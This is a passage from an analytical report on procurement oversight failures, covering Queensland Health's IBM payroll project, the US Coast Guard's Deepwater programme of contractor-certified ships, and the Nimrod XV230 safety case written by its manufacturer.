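| December 2008 | The Monday pay run must finish within 6 hours, or IBM is in default | A run had taken more than 10 hours, but the project continued | A Queensland Health steering committee |
| May 2009 | No severity 1 or 2 defects at the start of phase 3 | Phase 3 began with many severity 2 defects, and the grades gave way to a simpler question: must this be fixed before launch? | The project board dropped the grades |
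| July 2009 | No severity 1 or 2 defects at the start of the next phase | A number of severity 2 defects became severity 3 | Queensland Health, CorpTech and IBM |
| September 2009 | The same | Phase 4 began with 11 severity 2 defects | The project directorate, which reported to the board |
| December 2009 | No severity 1 or 2 defects at the end of testing | Severity 2 defects no longer blocked the system if there was a "comprehensive management plan" for them | IBM and the state, through a contract change |

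IBM prompted the December 2009 contract change by giving notice that it couldn't clear the severity 2 defects on time. It blamed other suppliers, disagreements over grading and the time needed for retesting. The change lowered the pass level and declared that the system had passed. For the July regrading, CorpTech officials sent their superior a briefing that gave no reason beyond the parties' agreement. One of the officials, James Brown, told the inquiry he had relied on the working group that assessed the defects.

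David Manfield, an IT expert who advised the inquiry, said that regrading a defect can be acceptable if the team documents the decision and has a safe way to work around the problem. Someone still has to fix the defect eventually, though, and he was greatly concerned by regrading on this scale. Jones complained in January 2010 that the management plan was filling up with defects that nobody had analysed.

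IBM also had seats on the project board, so it helped decide whether its own product was ready. The auditors found another potential conflict of interest in IBM's being both project manager and main supplier. But state officials also had seats on the board, and Chesterman found that they agreed to the contract changes willingly.

IBM had also run the earlier tests of whether the system's parts worked together. KJ Ross audited that work three times between December 2008 and April 2009 and found serious gaps each time. The state still accepted IBM's completion report in May. This was close to letting the contractor certify its own work, as happened in the US Coast Guard's Deepwater programme.

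### The decision to launch

Cowan wrote in his final report that the state could either delay the launch and test the whole system properly, or go ahead and accept an unknown number of further defects. He had tested only about 60% of the pay situations that would arise in real use, so the other 40% probably contained more errors. Manfield told the inquiry, "I haven't seen such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project."

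The project directorate replied that delay was at least as risky. LATTICE's maker no longer supported it, and if it collapsed, 78,000 people might not be paid at all. Officials also expected a delay to cost $1 million a month, and the staff were exhausted. These were serious concerns, but a CorpTech team had kept LATTICE running for well over a year. The team's head, Philip Hood, said they would have continued if the launch had slipped, though with growing risk. Chesterman accepted that LATTICE might fail but found that fear of this had kept officials from calmly comparing the two risks.

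The state would have benefited from running the old and new systems together for a full pay cycle, paying people from the old one and examining every difference, much as the Massachusetts hospitals ran Epic's new model silently. The departments told the auditors they had done this for a sample of 10% of employees. They decided early not to do it for everyone, and Manfield criticised them for not reconsidering as defects accumulated.

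The board approved the launch by telephone at 7 am on 14 March 2010, with IBM's programme manager among those present.

### Wrong pay and the final cost

The first payday, on 24 March, went fairly well, partly because the system didn't yet have to process backdated roster changes. Those began with the second pay run, when processing slowed and errors in passing data between the rostering and payroll software built up faster than expected. Many employees were overpaid, underpaid or not paid at all. iTnews' *QLD Health payroll bungle to cost $1.25 billion* reports more than 35,000 payroll anomalies after the launch. It is hard to say how much worse this was than before, because staff had already been making about 15,000 corrections after each pay run on the old system. The trade publication CIO later reported that overpayments and emergency cash payments were continuing at a reduced level.

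| | Original plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 31 July 2008 | 14 March 2010 |
| IBM's price for the hospital payroll | $6.19 million | $25.7 million |

The project had cost $64.5 million by the end of March 2010, including the departments' own spending. The system then needed about 1,000 people to process each fortnight's pay. KPMG, an accounting firm that reviewed the payroll for a new state government in 2012, estimated that it would cost $1.25 billion up to 2017, according to iTnews. Only part of that is due to the system's failure, since paying 78,000 people would have been expensive under any system.

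The state had passed up earlier chances to put pressure on IBM. Its lawyers recommended a formal notice of breach in August 2008, and CorpTech's contract managers prepared drafts. But senior officials preferred to keep a good working relationship, and IBM's programme manager warned that a legal dispute would divert people from the project. In a settlement in September 2010, IBM agreed to fix some defects and the state gave up its claims for the losses. Chesterman found that the state had investigated too little before settling. Queensland sued IBM anyway in 2013, but in 2015 the state's Supreme Court held that the settlement had released the company.

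### IBM's defence and the inquiry's answer

IBM argued that a software developer can know what correct pay is only from the requirements its customer supplies. One of its managers, John Gower, confirmed that the system would not apply a rule in an award if Queensland Health hadn't passed it on. IBM also said the state kept changing the scope after agreeing to it, and that the wrong payments came from problems outside the software.

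Chesterman agreed with much of this. He called Queensland Health "passive, perhaps lazy" in explaining its needs, and he considered Atzeni's negligence perhaps the largest cause of the higher cost. IBM had openly stated the limits of its scope, and he thought officials were grossly negligent to ignore those limits and assume they would still get a working payroll. He identified no breach of contract in how the project was run, because the parties had agreed to change the contract each time they departed from it.

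But he didn't accept that IBM was merely following instructions. The state had hired it to design the system and manage the project, and its bid had advertised experience with this kind of work. IBM also knew that the original scope couldn't produce a working payroll. He thought it left the scope vague because it could charge for the changes later. He also found that software defects had contributed materially to the wrong payments, alongside problems in how the hospitals handled payroll. The Queensland Audit Office noted, for example, that the hospitals had introduced a new fax server and reassigned processing duties at the same time as the new system.

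### Supplier drafting and a weak buyer

Letting IBM write the scope of its own contract caused some of the damage. IBM defined the scope narrowly, set a low price for it and then earned money from the work it had left out. A fixed price gives a buyer little protection when the supplier also defines what the price covers. IBM's list of requirements would have done further harm if Queensland Health had accepted it as the basis for testing, because the system could have passed while paying people wrongly.

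It is much less clear that the state would have written a better scope itself. Its officials hadn't gathered their own requirements, and they barely used the chance to correct IBM's. The state did much better with the acceptance test. The hospitals' project office set a strict rule and hired a capable tester, who found the problems and reported them clearly. The rule failed because the people who wanted to launch could also change it. A buyer could reduce that risk by requiring someone outside the project to approve any change to the pass levels.

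The auditors also examined three programmes meant to serve the whole Queensland government, at an estimated cost of $545 million. All three were behind schedule, and the department in charge couldn't show whether the expected savings would arrive. In Western Australia, the state's economic regulator found in 2011 that a similar attempt to share payroll and other office services had cost $401 million for minimal savings. It concluded that no Australian government had yet fully succeeded with such a project. The problems therefore seem to have extended beyond IBM, but neither review separates the effect of poor requirements or inexpert buyers from the effect of trying to fit one system to many departments.

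Chesterman also heard about a successful project at Mater Misericordiae Health Services, where Malcolm Thatcher, the chief information officer, had overseen the introduction of a new staff management system. Mater spent three years working out what it needed, compared with about a month for Queensland Health.

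## The Coast Guard's Deepwater programme and standards chosen by the contractor

In 2002 the US Coast Guard gave up much more control than Queensland, which had let its supplier draft the scope but kept its own acceptance test. Under its Deepwater programme, the Coast Guard hired a contractor to decide which ships and aircraft it needed, choose most of the technical standards for the ships, supply the ships and certify that they met the standards. Federal auditors followed those standards from the first draft to the finished ships, which makes Deepwater a useful case even though it wasn't an AI purchase.

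### A whole fleet as one package

In the late 1990s the Coast Guard had 93 ageing cutters (its larger ships) and patrol boats, and 207 ageing aircraft. Many of them would reach retirement age within a few years of each other. The Coast Guard decided to buy a "system of systems", a single package of ships, aircraft and electronics designed to work together, instead of replacing one class at a time as usual. It expected better value from a fleet planned as a whole, according to *Coast Guard Deepwater Program* (O'Rourke, 2007), an analysis for Congress. It hired a systems integrator, the role IBM had in Queensland, partly because it thought the job was too big for its small acquisition staff.

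Three industry teams competed for the contract, and in June 2002 the Coast Guard chose Integrated Coast Guard Systems (ICGS), a joint venture of the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The contract ran for five years, with up to five extensions, and the Coast Guard estimated that the whole programme would cost $17 billion.

Under Deepwater's performance-based contract, the Coast Guard asked for very broad outcomes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the example of "the ability to interdict illegal immigrants" in *As Deepwater Systems Integrator, Coast Guard Is Reassessing Costs and Capabilities* (2009). ICGS turned these outcomes into a list of ships and aircraft, each with its own specifications. Coast Guard officials said they had to buy everything in the proposal.

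Lockheed and Northrop also decided whether to make each item themselves or buy it from another company. GAO's *Coast Guard's Deepwater Program Needs Increased Attention to Management and Contractor Oversight* (2004) found that the joint venture's own policy encouraged competitions but didn't require them. In *Coast Guard Efforts to Improve Management and Address Operational Challenges*, Caldwell (2007) warned senators about the conflict of interest, saying that an integrator answers to shareholders whose interests may not match the government's.

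Lockheed told Congress that competition was healthy. It said it had awarded 43% of its subcontracts competitively, or 94% including those that qualified for a legal exception to competition. A reader who saw only the 94% might think rival suppliers had bid for nearly all the subcontracts.

### How 1,175 standards became mostly guidance

The Coast Guard started by writing its own standards, 1,175 of them, for designing, building and certifying the new cutters. It wrote them with the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, which sets technical rules for ships and checks that they comply. In *Deepwater*, Skinner (2007), then inspector general of the Coast Guard's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, described to Congress what happened to the standards.

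Before awarding the Deepwater contract, the Coast Guard showed the standards to the competing teams. After hearing their comments, it turned 85% of the standards, about 1,000, into guidance and kept about 175 binding. The teams could then choose their own alternatives, and the contract included no way to ensure that an alternative was as good as the standard it replaced. The winner gained authority over every design decision and could certify that its own ships complied.

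Suppose one of the original standards required a hull joint to survive 30 years of flexing in North Pacific waves, and a bidder replaced it with a commercial standard based on 20 years in calmer water. The bidder could build the joint, test it and truthfully certify that it met the standard in the contract, even though it might crack ten years sooner than the original standard allowed.

The bidders may have had good reasons to want changes, since long lists of government standards often rule out cheaper commercial equipment. But the Coast Guard could have allowed alternatives and still asked the American Bureau of Shipping to compare each one with the original standard. That would have meant a thousand comparisons, which is not much work for a $17 billion programme.

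The Coast Guard's engineers couldn't easily correct a poor choice later. They had the role of expert "advisor", and ICGS could ignore their advice "regardless of its proven validity", as Skinner put it. Joint teams of Coast Guard and company staff were supposed to settle disagreements, but the contractor led them, and in the first year most had no charter setting out what they could decide.

### The National Security Cutter

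The Coast Guard planned to buy eight National Security Cutters, the largest of the new ships. Skinner told another House hearing (*Deepwater*, 2007) that the Coast Guard's technical experts had raised concerns about the cutter's structure in December 2002, six months after the contract award. The Coast Guard still authorised production in June 2004, and the inspector general's staff couldn't find out why.

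The experts were worried about fatigue strength, which is a structure's ability to take repeated stress without cracking. The contract required a ship that would last 30 years, and the hull wasn't strong enough to last that long in Caribbean and Gulf of Alaska conditions. The Coast Guard concluded that the ships would be safe in the near term. It decided to reinforce the first two after delivery, which would avoid further delay, and to change the design of the other six.

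It is unclear whether the contractor broke the contract. Skinner said in 2007 that the cutter wouldn't meet the performance specifications in the original contract, but also that these were unclear enough for Coast Guard officials to disagree about them, both with ICGS and among themselves. In 2009 his office reported that the Coast Guard would not try to recover the cost of the problems. According to Washington Technology's *IG* (2009), the report said the Coast Guard had found the defects "even though contract terms have been met" and had renegotiated part of the contract to deal with them. The renegotiation may explain why the two accounts differ. Whether or not the contractor broke the contract, the Coast Guard gave up any claim for the repairs, even though it had seen the weakness before construction began.

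### The lengthened patrol boats

ICGS also planned to lengthen the Coast Guard's 49 patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. The extra length would make room for a stern ramp to launch a small boat, and the conversion would add a better pilot house and new electronics. The Coast Guard received the first converted boat in March 2004. That September, its hull buckled as the crew ran from Hurricane Ivan. After repairs and reinforcement, a second boat's hull deformed in a different place. The Coast Guard stopped the conversions at eight boats in 2005, took all eight out of service on 30 November 2006, and later decided to abandon the repairs and retire the boats. GAO puts the money allocated to the conversions at about $95 million.

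These boats are the programme's best-known failure, but they are weaker evidence against self-certification than they seem. In testimony that O'Rourke reprints, Northrop Grumman said that Coast Guard staff made up half of the 46 people at the first design review and received dozens of drawings and analyses. It also said that the staff identified no risk of buckling at the last review before work began. The American Bureau of Shipping, an independent assessor, then approved the first conversion. By Northrop's account, however, the bureau had examined the hull extension and the new deckhouse, not the area near the middle of the hull that buckled.

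Engineers never agreed on a single cause. Northrop pointed to a beam in the first boat that the original builders had failed to weld, and acknowledged that an early calculation had overstated the hull's margin of strength. Admiral Thad Allen, the head of the Coast Guard, believed the lengthened design had too little structure to carry the added weight.

Self-certification failed more clearly on the boats' electronics. The contract required low-smoke cables, which are safer in a fire, and outdoor equipment that could withstand specified weather. Skinner found that the contractor had installed hundreds of cables that were not low-smoke before the Coast Guard approved an exception. The Coast Guard accepted and operated four boats without knowing how dangerous the cables were. The contractor also installed hundreds of outdoor components knowing that they did not meet the requirements or that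 nobody had verified them.

According to a statement published by The Maritime Executive (2007), the contractor wrongly claimed in some of its self-certification papers that no standard applied to the outdoor equipment. When it later planned to ask for a waiver, it argued that the boats were unlikely to face the rough seas and weather described in the contract. Skinner said that if the Coast Guard had read the self-certification papers more thoroughly, it would have seen that the contractor hadn't complied with the weather standard.

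Lockheed, which was responsible for the electronics, considered the problems minor. It said it couldn't confirm that 85 of the roughly 490 cables on each boat were low-smoke. Many of these were small, such as those between a computer and a printer, and others ran outside, where smoke would do little harm. Lockheed had expected the Coast Guard to approve the exception, and it had reported the weather problem itself in 2005. The inspector general confirmed only two of the four complaints that a former Lockheed engineer had made about the boats, and said the Coast Guard had withdrawn the boats for unrelated reasons.

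The cables may well have been safe enough, but the Coast Guard approved the exception only after four boats had been delivered, when refusing would have meant removing cables from boats already in use.

### Good marks for the contractor

While these problems were developing, the Coast Guard was giving ICGS high scores. The contract included an annual award fee, a bonus that depended on those scores. In the first year, officials rated the company at 87% and paid it $4.0 million of a possible $4.6 million, despite documented problems with schedule, performance and cost control. GAO found that they had left out the comments of the specialist who monitored ship design and delivery. Over the first four years, the scores ranged from 87% to 92%, and the fees totalled more than $16 million.

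Some of the Coast Guard's measures had little to do with ships. GAO's *Status of Efforts to Improve Deepwater Program Management and Address Operational Challenges* (2007) reports that the Coast Guard had judged the joint teams on factors such as how often they met, who attended and whether they had received training. The teams therefore got good marks while the National Security Cutter was having problems. In 2006, when deciding whether to extend the contract, the Coast Guard used models that assumed all the new equipment worked fully. It rated ICGS "marginal" on customer satisfaction but still gave it 43 of a possible 60 extra months.

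The Coast Guard also judged Deepwater's cost against the contractor's own figures. It had planned to compare the programme's lifetime cost with the cost of replacing its fleet one class at a time, but instead compared it with ICGS's estimate of $71 billion plus 10%. A contractor judged this way looks economical if its first estimate was high. GAO recommended returning to the original comparison, but the Coast Guard declined, so it couldn't show whether buying everything as one package had saved money.

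### The case for the contract

GAO found that, as of early 2007, the first delivery was on or ahead of schedule for seven of Deepwater's ten classes of new or upgraded ships and aircraft.

| First delivery in each class, January 2007 | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| Ahead of schedule | 4 |
| On schedule | 3 |
| Behind schedule | 3 |

The count is fairly generous to the programme. It uses delivery dates that the Coast Guard had revised in 2005, and one of the three classes on schedule is the National Security Cutter, which had a weak hull. Three of the five aircraft classes were upgrades of existing aircraft, and all three were on time or early. The programme did best where the contractor was improving something that already worked, although this wasn't always easy, as with the patrol boats.

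The helicopters' old engines had been losing power in flight, and Skinner agreed that the new ones solved the problem. He had recommended that the Coast Guard's own repair centre run the project. Officials refused, saying that using ICGS reduced the operational, legal and cost risks, but Skinner was never convinced. The repair centre did the work on 72 of the first 84 helicopters anyway, while ICGS and Lockheed received an estimated $46 million or more in administrative expenses and fees.

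Most of the cost growth had little to do with who wrote the standards. The estimated cost of the whole programme rose from $17 billion to $24 billion mainly because the Coast Guard took on new security duties after the September 2001 attacks and needed more capable equipment. The expected cost of the eight National Security Cutters rose by $1.3 billion between 2007 and 2009. Correcting the fatigue problem on the first three accounted for $86 million of that increase, or about 7%. Changes in labour costs, material prices and similar factors added five times as much as the fatigue correction.

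Some critics thought a private integrator would always have a conflict of interest. O'Rourke reports that others, including GAO and the Defense Acquisition University, thought the idea of using one was basically sound and blamed how the Coast Guard had written the contract. The Coast Guard partly accepted the criticism. In May 2007 two of its officers told Congress that simply stating performance requirements and leaving the design to industry "doesn't work in our complex system acquisition". They said ship contracts should be "much more specification-based".

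### After the Coast Guard took over

In April 2007 Admiral Allen announced that the Coast Guard would become its own systems integrator. It gave its engineers formal authority over technical standards and promised the American Bureau of Shipping a larger role. The years that followed can be compared only roughly with the ICGS period, because the Coast Guard changed many things at once and was buying different ships.

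A seller's standard can be too strict, as the Coast Guard discovered early on when it wrote its own requirements for a new patrol aircraft. ICGS had set a higher target than necessary for the share of time each aircraft should be ready to fly. A senior official told GAO that the target would have needlessly raised the cost of maintaining and operating the aircraft. ICGS's contract also covered support for the equipment it supplied, so a higher target could have brought it more work, but there is no evidence that it set the target for that reason.

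The Coast Guard also learned that its $24.2 billion budget was based on what ICGS expected the contracts to cost. Its new estimates for seven parts of the programme were $2.7 billion, or 39%, higher in total than the earlier ones. Some of the increase was new cost growth, and some was for items missing from the earlier figure, such as a flight simulator and enough spare parts for the patrol aircraft.

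A new patrol boat, the Fast Response Cutter, benefited from the change. ICGS had proposed a composite hull, but the Coast Guard suspended the design in 2006 after independent reviewers found that the boat would be too heavy and need four engines. The Coast Guard then held an open competition for a boat based on a proven design, and Bollinger Shipyards won in 2008. Bollinger had also been a partner in the failed conversions, so a change of builder can't explain a better result. However, building a new boat from a proven design is easier than lengthening a 20-year-old hull.

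Other problems remained. In January 2005, 16% of the posts in the Deepwater office were vacant. In April 2009, the vacancy rate in the larger acquisition branch was also 16%, and about 170 contractor employees were helping to fill the gap. The Coast Guard also kept ordering ships before it had fully tested them. It expected to have six of the eight National Security Cutters built or under contract by the time operational testing ended in 2011.

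The Offshore Patrol Cutter, a class of 25 ships, is a better test of whether having the buyer choose the standards solves these problems. The Coast Guard adopted the Navy's technical rules for it, with some changes, and required the shipbuilder to have the American Bureau of Shipping confirm compliance. GAO's *Offshore Patrol Cutter Program Needs to Mature Technology and Design* (2023) nevertheless describes a familiar decision to start building too soon.

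| | National Security Cutter | Offshore Patrol Cutter |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose most of the technical standards | The contractor | The Coast Guard |
| Who certified compliance | The contractor | The American Bureau of Shipping |
| Known problem when the Coast Guard authorised construction | Its engineers doubted the hull's strength | The design was incomplete and a crane was unproven |
| Change in estimated cost | $3.45 billion to $4.75 billion, 2007 to 2009 | $12.5 billion to $17.6 billion, 2012 to 2022 |

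The crane, called a davit, lowers small boats into the water and lifts them out. The Coast Guard wanted it to work in waves of 8 to 13 feet because most of its operating areas have seas that rough at least half the time. The requirement was based on what crews needed, but no davit on the market could meet it. The Coast Guard had meant to avoid new technology, but in December 2017 the shipbuilder, Eastern Shipbuilding Group, switched to a supplier with a novel electric design. Construction of the first ship began the following year without a finished design or a proven davit.

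In 2020 the Coast Guard agreed with GAO that it should settle the design and show that the davit worked before starting the third ship, but in April 2021 it authorised construction of that ship without doing either. Queensland's officials had treated their own pass levels similarly.

The estimated cost of each class of cutter rose by about two-fifths. The increases cover different periods and have different causes, including a hurricane that badly disrupted Eastern's work in 2018, so they can't show that one approach was cheaper. They suggest that taking back control of the standards wasn't enough to keep costs down. As of June 2023, Eastern hadn't delivered the first ship, so it was too early to say whether the Coast Guard's standards had produced a stronger hull.

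### Future Combat Systems and the limits set by Congress

The Army used the same kind of contractor for Future Combat Systems, a planned family of vehicles, drones and weapons linked by a common network. Boeing led the work as systems integrator, with the technology company SAIC as its partner. In April 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, announced that he would cancel the vehicles. He objected mainly that their design didn't reflect what the Army had learned about roadside bombs and close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also thought the contract's fees gave the government too little influence over costs. An ordinary contractor could have designed the wrong vehicle too, so the cancellation is only partial evidence against the integrator role.

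Congress had already begun to restrict that role. The defence authorisation act for 2007 barred integrators on major military systems from having a direct financial interest in building the individual parts, with some exceptions. Under the act for 2008, the Defense Department could, from October 2010, give the role on a major system only to a company already performing it there.

The Coast Guard Authorization Act of 2010 then barred the Coast Guard from using private integrators on new contracts. This mostly confirmed the Coast Guard's own policy, since it had already decided to give ICGS no further work after January 2011. The act's certification rules may matter more. For large purchases, the Coast Guard or an independent third party must certify the finished product, and contractors may not certify their own. The Coast Guard must also keep the authority to set technical requirements, but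 it can still relax them after hearing from bidders, as it did with the 1,000 standards before the 2002 contract.

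## The Nimrod aircraft and a safety case written by the manufacturer

The Deepwater contractor could certify that its own ships met the standards. The UK's Ministry of Defence had more checks, on paper, for the Nimrod, an ageing patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) used for reconnaissance. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the case that the aircraft was safe. A second company was supposed to check that work but approved it without reading it, and the ministry made the final decision. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

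### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* divides a safety case into five questions: what the system is, what could go wrong, how bad that could be, what anyone has done or could do about it, and what happens if it goes wrong anyway.

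For the care home's floor sensors, the main claim might be that a resident who falls at night will get help within ten minutes. Smaller claims would support it, such as that the sensors detect falls in bathrooms and a carer is always free to respond. The home could support the first with trial results and the second with its staff rota. If the rota shows one carer for sixty residents, the argument fails, however good the sensors are. Somebody also has to explain why the trial results show that residents will be safe.

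Britain's nuclear industry has had to produce safety cases since 1965. Offshore oil companies followed in 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the disaster, thought the operator should prepare the case, mainly to prove to itself that its activities were safe, and then keep discussing it with a regulator. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make the safety argument for their own part. The Military Aviation Authority says this works because airliners fly in stable, well-understood conditions, which military aircraft often don't. Some AI developers now write similar arguments about their own models.

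The armed forces were late to adopt safety cases. The ministry made them compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when BAE had already started work on the Nimrod's.

### The fire

The Nimrod was based on the Comet airliner. XV230, the aircraft that exploded, was the first Nimrod to join the RAF, in October 1969. The Nimrod's manufacturers made three design decisions that eventually brought fuel and heat together. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a "cross-feed" duct, which carried very hot air from the engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit to the duct, and in about 1989 the company added permanent equipment for refuelling in mid-air. Both manufacturers later became part of BAE Systems.

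In a 2013 speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Charles Haddon-Cave described XV230's last minutes. Within 90 seconds of refuelling from a tanker, the crew had a fire warning and a smoke warning. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

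Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, investigated the loss for two years at the defence secretary's request and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His inquiry had no statutory powers, worked in ministry premises and borrowed some ministry staff. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, still thought the inquiry's conclusions and its naming of individuals left no doubt about its independence.

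Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached the hot duct in a compartment, the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. The overflow valve and the duct were both working as designed, so quite possibly no part of the aircraft failed. Anyone who looked only for components that might break would have missed the danger.

### An aircraft that everyone thought was safe

BAE did the first two phases of the safety case, in which it was supposed to identify and assess the hazards. The ministry's Nimrod team, which managed the fleet's support and airworthiness, did the third phase and dealt with whatever remained. QinetiQ, a defence technology company created from the ministry's research agency, was the independent adviser. Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* puts the cost at £400,000.

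In the review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He thinks the people involved undermined all of it by assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led them to treat it as paperwork.

The Nimrod's record was weaker evidence of its safety than people thought. The RAF had already lost other Nimrods, including one that its crew ditched because of a fire they couldn't put out. Even a perfect record can be luck, because a fleet with a fault that causes one fire in every 300,000 flying hours on average has about a 37% chance of flying that long without one. The RAF had also changed how it used the aircraft, with permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989 and much heavier use over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, so flights from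 the 1970s were poor evidence about the risk of fuel overflowing in mid-air.

The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in the safety case that were wrong.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only when the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout flights, supplying the extra air conditioning |
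| Insulation kept the surface of the hot ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006 |

The first error was especially harmful because a reader would have thought the aircraft could put out a fire in that area. An engineer could have corrected it by inspecting the bay. The Nimrod crews could have corrected the second error, and the mechanics who repaired the leaks could have corrected the fourth.

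BAE didn't ask them, and the ministry's team failed to make sure it did. In a 2017 speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that very few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had known the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton, gave full access to it.

BAE also had a conflict of interest. It was examining design decisions made by companies it had absorbed, which gave it a reason to be lenient. But in his summary, Haddon-Cave blames rushed and badly managed work, and he doesn't accuse BAE of knowing about the fire risk and concealing it.

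### The hazards BAE left open

When BAE finished its work, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that it hadn't shown they were under control, and 30% "Unclassified", without a risk rating. Some hazards were in both groups. For many of the hazards in these groups, BAE had written only a vague recommendation that someone should do "further work".

One of the hazards in both groups was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire involving the cross-feed duct. BAE had identified the right part of the aircraft but hadn't assessed the danger properly. According to Haddon-Cave, its staff gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards they had left open. He said in 2017 that the ministry signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

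The ministry's team could have found the problem without any knowledge of aircraft design by counting the open hazards in BAE's reports, but it didn't read the reports carefully. The team had delegated the project to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and it didn't follow its own safety plan.

QinetiQ had the same opportunity, but it sent someone to the crucial meeting who hadn't been properly briefed and asked no intelligent questions. It later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports, contrary to the regulations. Unlike the test centre that Evolv paid, QinetiQ was working for the buyer, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the manufacturer. But it never clarified its role, and the ministry never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

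If three organisations each have an 80% chance of noticing a serious gap, and they look separately, the chance that all three miss it is less than 1%. That calculation doesn't apply when the second and third rely on what the first tells them. In 2004 the ministry's team and QinetiQ both accepted BAE's presentation in place of its reports, so the ministry in effect had one check instead of three.

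### How the fire risk became "Tolerable"

The ministry's team then had to decide what to do about the hazards BAE had left open. Ministry policy today requires a risk to life to be both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which broadly means that reducing it further would take effort out of all proportion to the benefit. The Nimrod team rated H73 as "Tolerable", on what Haddon-Cave calls a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis". Like the Queensland officials who regraded defects, the team made the hazard acceptable on paper without any change to the product.

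The team also had a warning from another Nimrod, XV227, when a duct supplying the extra air-conditioning unit ruptured in November 2004. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call". A proper investigation might have led someone to look again at H73 while the safety case was still under way. Graham Knight, whose son died on XV230, says that two years before the accident BAE recommended fitting fire detection systems to the fleet, according to Defense Industry Daily. If he is right, the company gave the ministry at least one useful warning.

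Haddon-Cave believes that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. Nobody can be certain, but the RAF's later actions support him. It stopped refuelling Nimrods in mid-air and using the very hot air systems in flight, which removed the danger without new aircraft or technology. Accepting those limits in 2004 would have been harder, because the RAF needed long flights over Iraq and Afghanistan and nobody had yet died. If H73 had been properly assessed, a senior officer would at least have had to make that choice knowingly.

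### How the review divided the blame

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, five of them from the ministry.

| Organisation | Responsibility, according to the review | People criticised |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | "Substantial" | 3 |
| The ministry's Nimrod team | "Substantial" | 3 |
| QinetiQ | "A share" | 2 |
| Senior leaders of the ministry's logistics organisation | "Particular responsibility" for cuts and reorganisation | 2 |

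The ministry's team received as much blame as the manufacturer because it had "outsourced its thinking". Haddon-Cave accepted outsourcing, but said in his 2013 speech that the buyer needs a rigorous contract and must remain an "intelligent customer", able to understand and question what it receives. He warned that outsourcing can erode the buyer's own skills and memory, sometimes irreversibly.

The Nimrod case suggests that an intelligent customer needs less expertise than it takes to write a safety case. The team needed somebody with the time to read the reports, the confidence to ask why so many hazards were open, and the sense to show the document to a flight crew. The RAF already employed people who knew that the duct stayed hot in flight. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work Haddon-Cave recommends, says that writing a safety case and challenging one are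 separate skills, and that organisations often lack the second.

The team had less time for this than it should have. In a chapter of the review called *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes years of reorganisation at the ministry and a target of cutting the logistics organisation's costs by 20%. The team's leader, George Baber, had to make savings, support two wars and keep old aircraft flying because their replacement was late. His superiors removed a senior level of oversight above him, and he said he felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave thinks these pressures partly explain the team's failures but don't excuse them.

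In 1998 an RAF review team also warned the ministry that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as before with far fewer people, and that this put safety at risk. In the notes of a meeting about the report, its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

### BAE's apology and the dispute about earlier cuts

BAE responded the day after the review came out. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), it acknowledged "a number of failings in our application of our internal processes and procedures", accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly. The statement covers careless work but doesn't address the more serious finding that BAE deliberately withheld information from its customer.

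BAE also said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is partly true, because enemy forces made investigators leave the crash site early and most of the wreckage later disappeared. But they had photographs and recording equipment from the aircraft, and accident investigators in Britain and the United States confirmed the RAF inquiry's main conclusions. The remaining uncertainty is whether the fuel came from an overflow or a leak. Whichever it was, Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel, and BAE had not assessed that duct's fire hazard.

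Three weeks later BAE's chairman rejected the review's conclusions, according to CAAT's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009). CAAT, which campaigns against the arms trade, quotes Haddon-Cave's findings that BAE breached its contract by failing to use reasonable care and skill, and that it met his inquiry with "a wall of denial and obfuscation".

The ministry admitted more. In March 2009, defending a claim by two of the families, it conceded that XV230 hadn't been airworthy and that its own breach of duty had caused the accident. After the review, the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised and accepted that the pursuit of savings had weakened the focus on safety.

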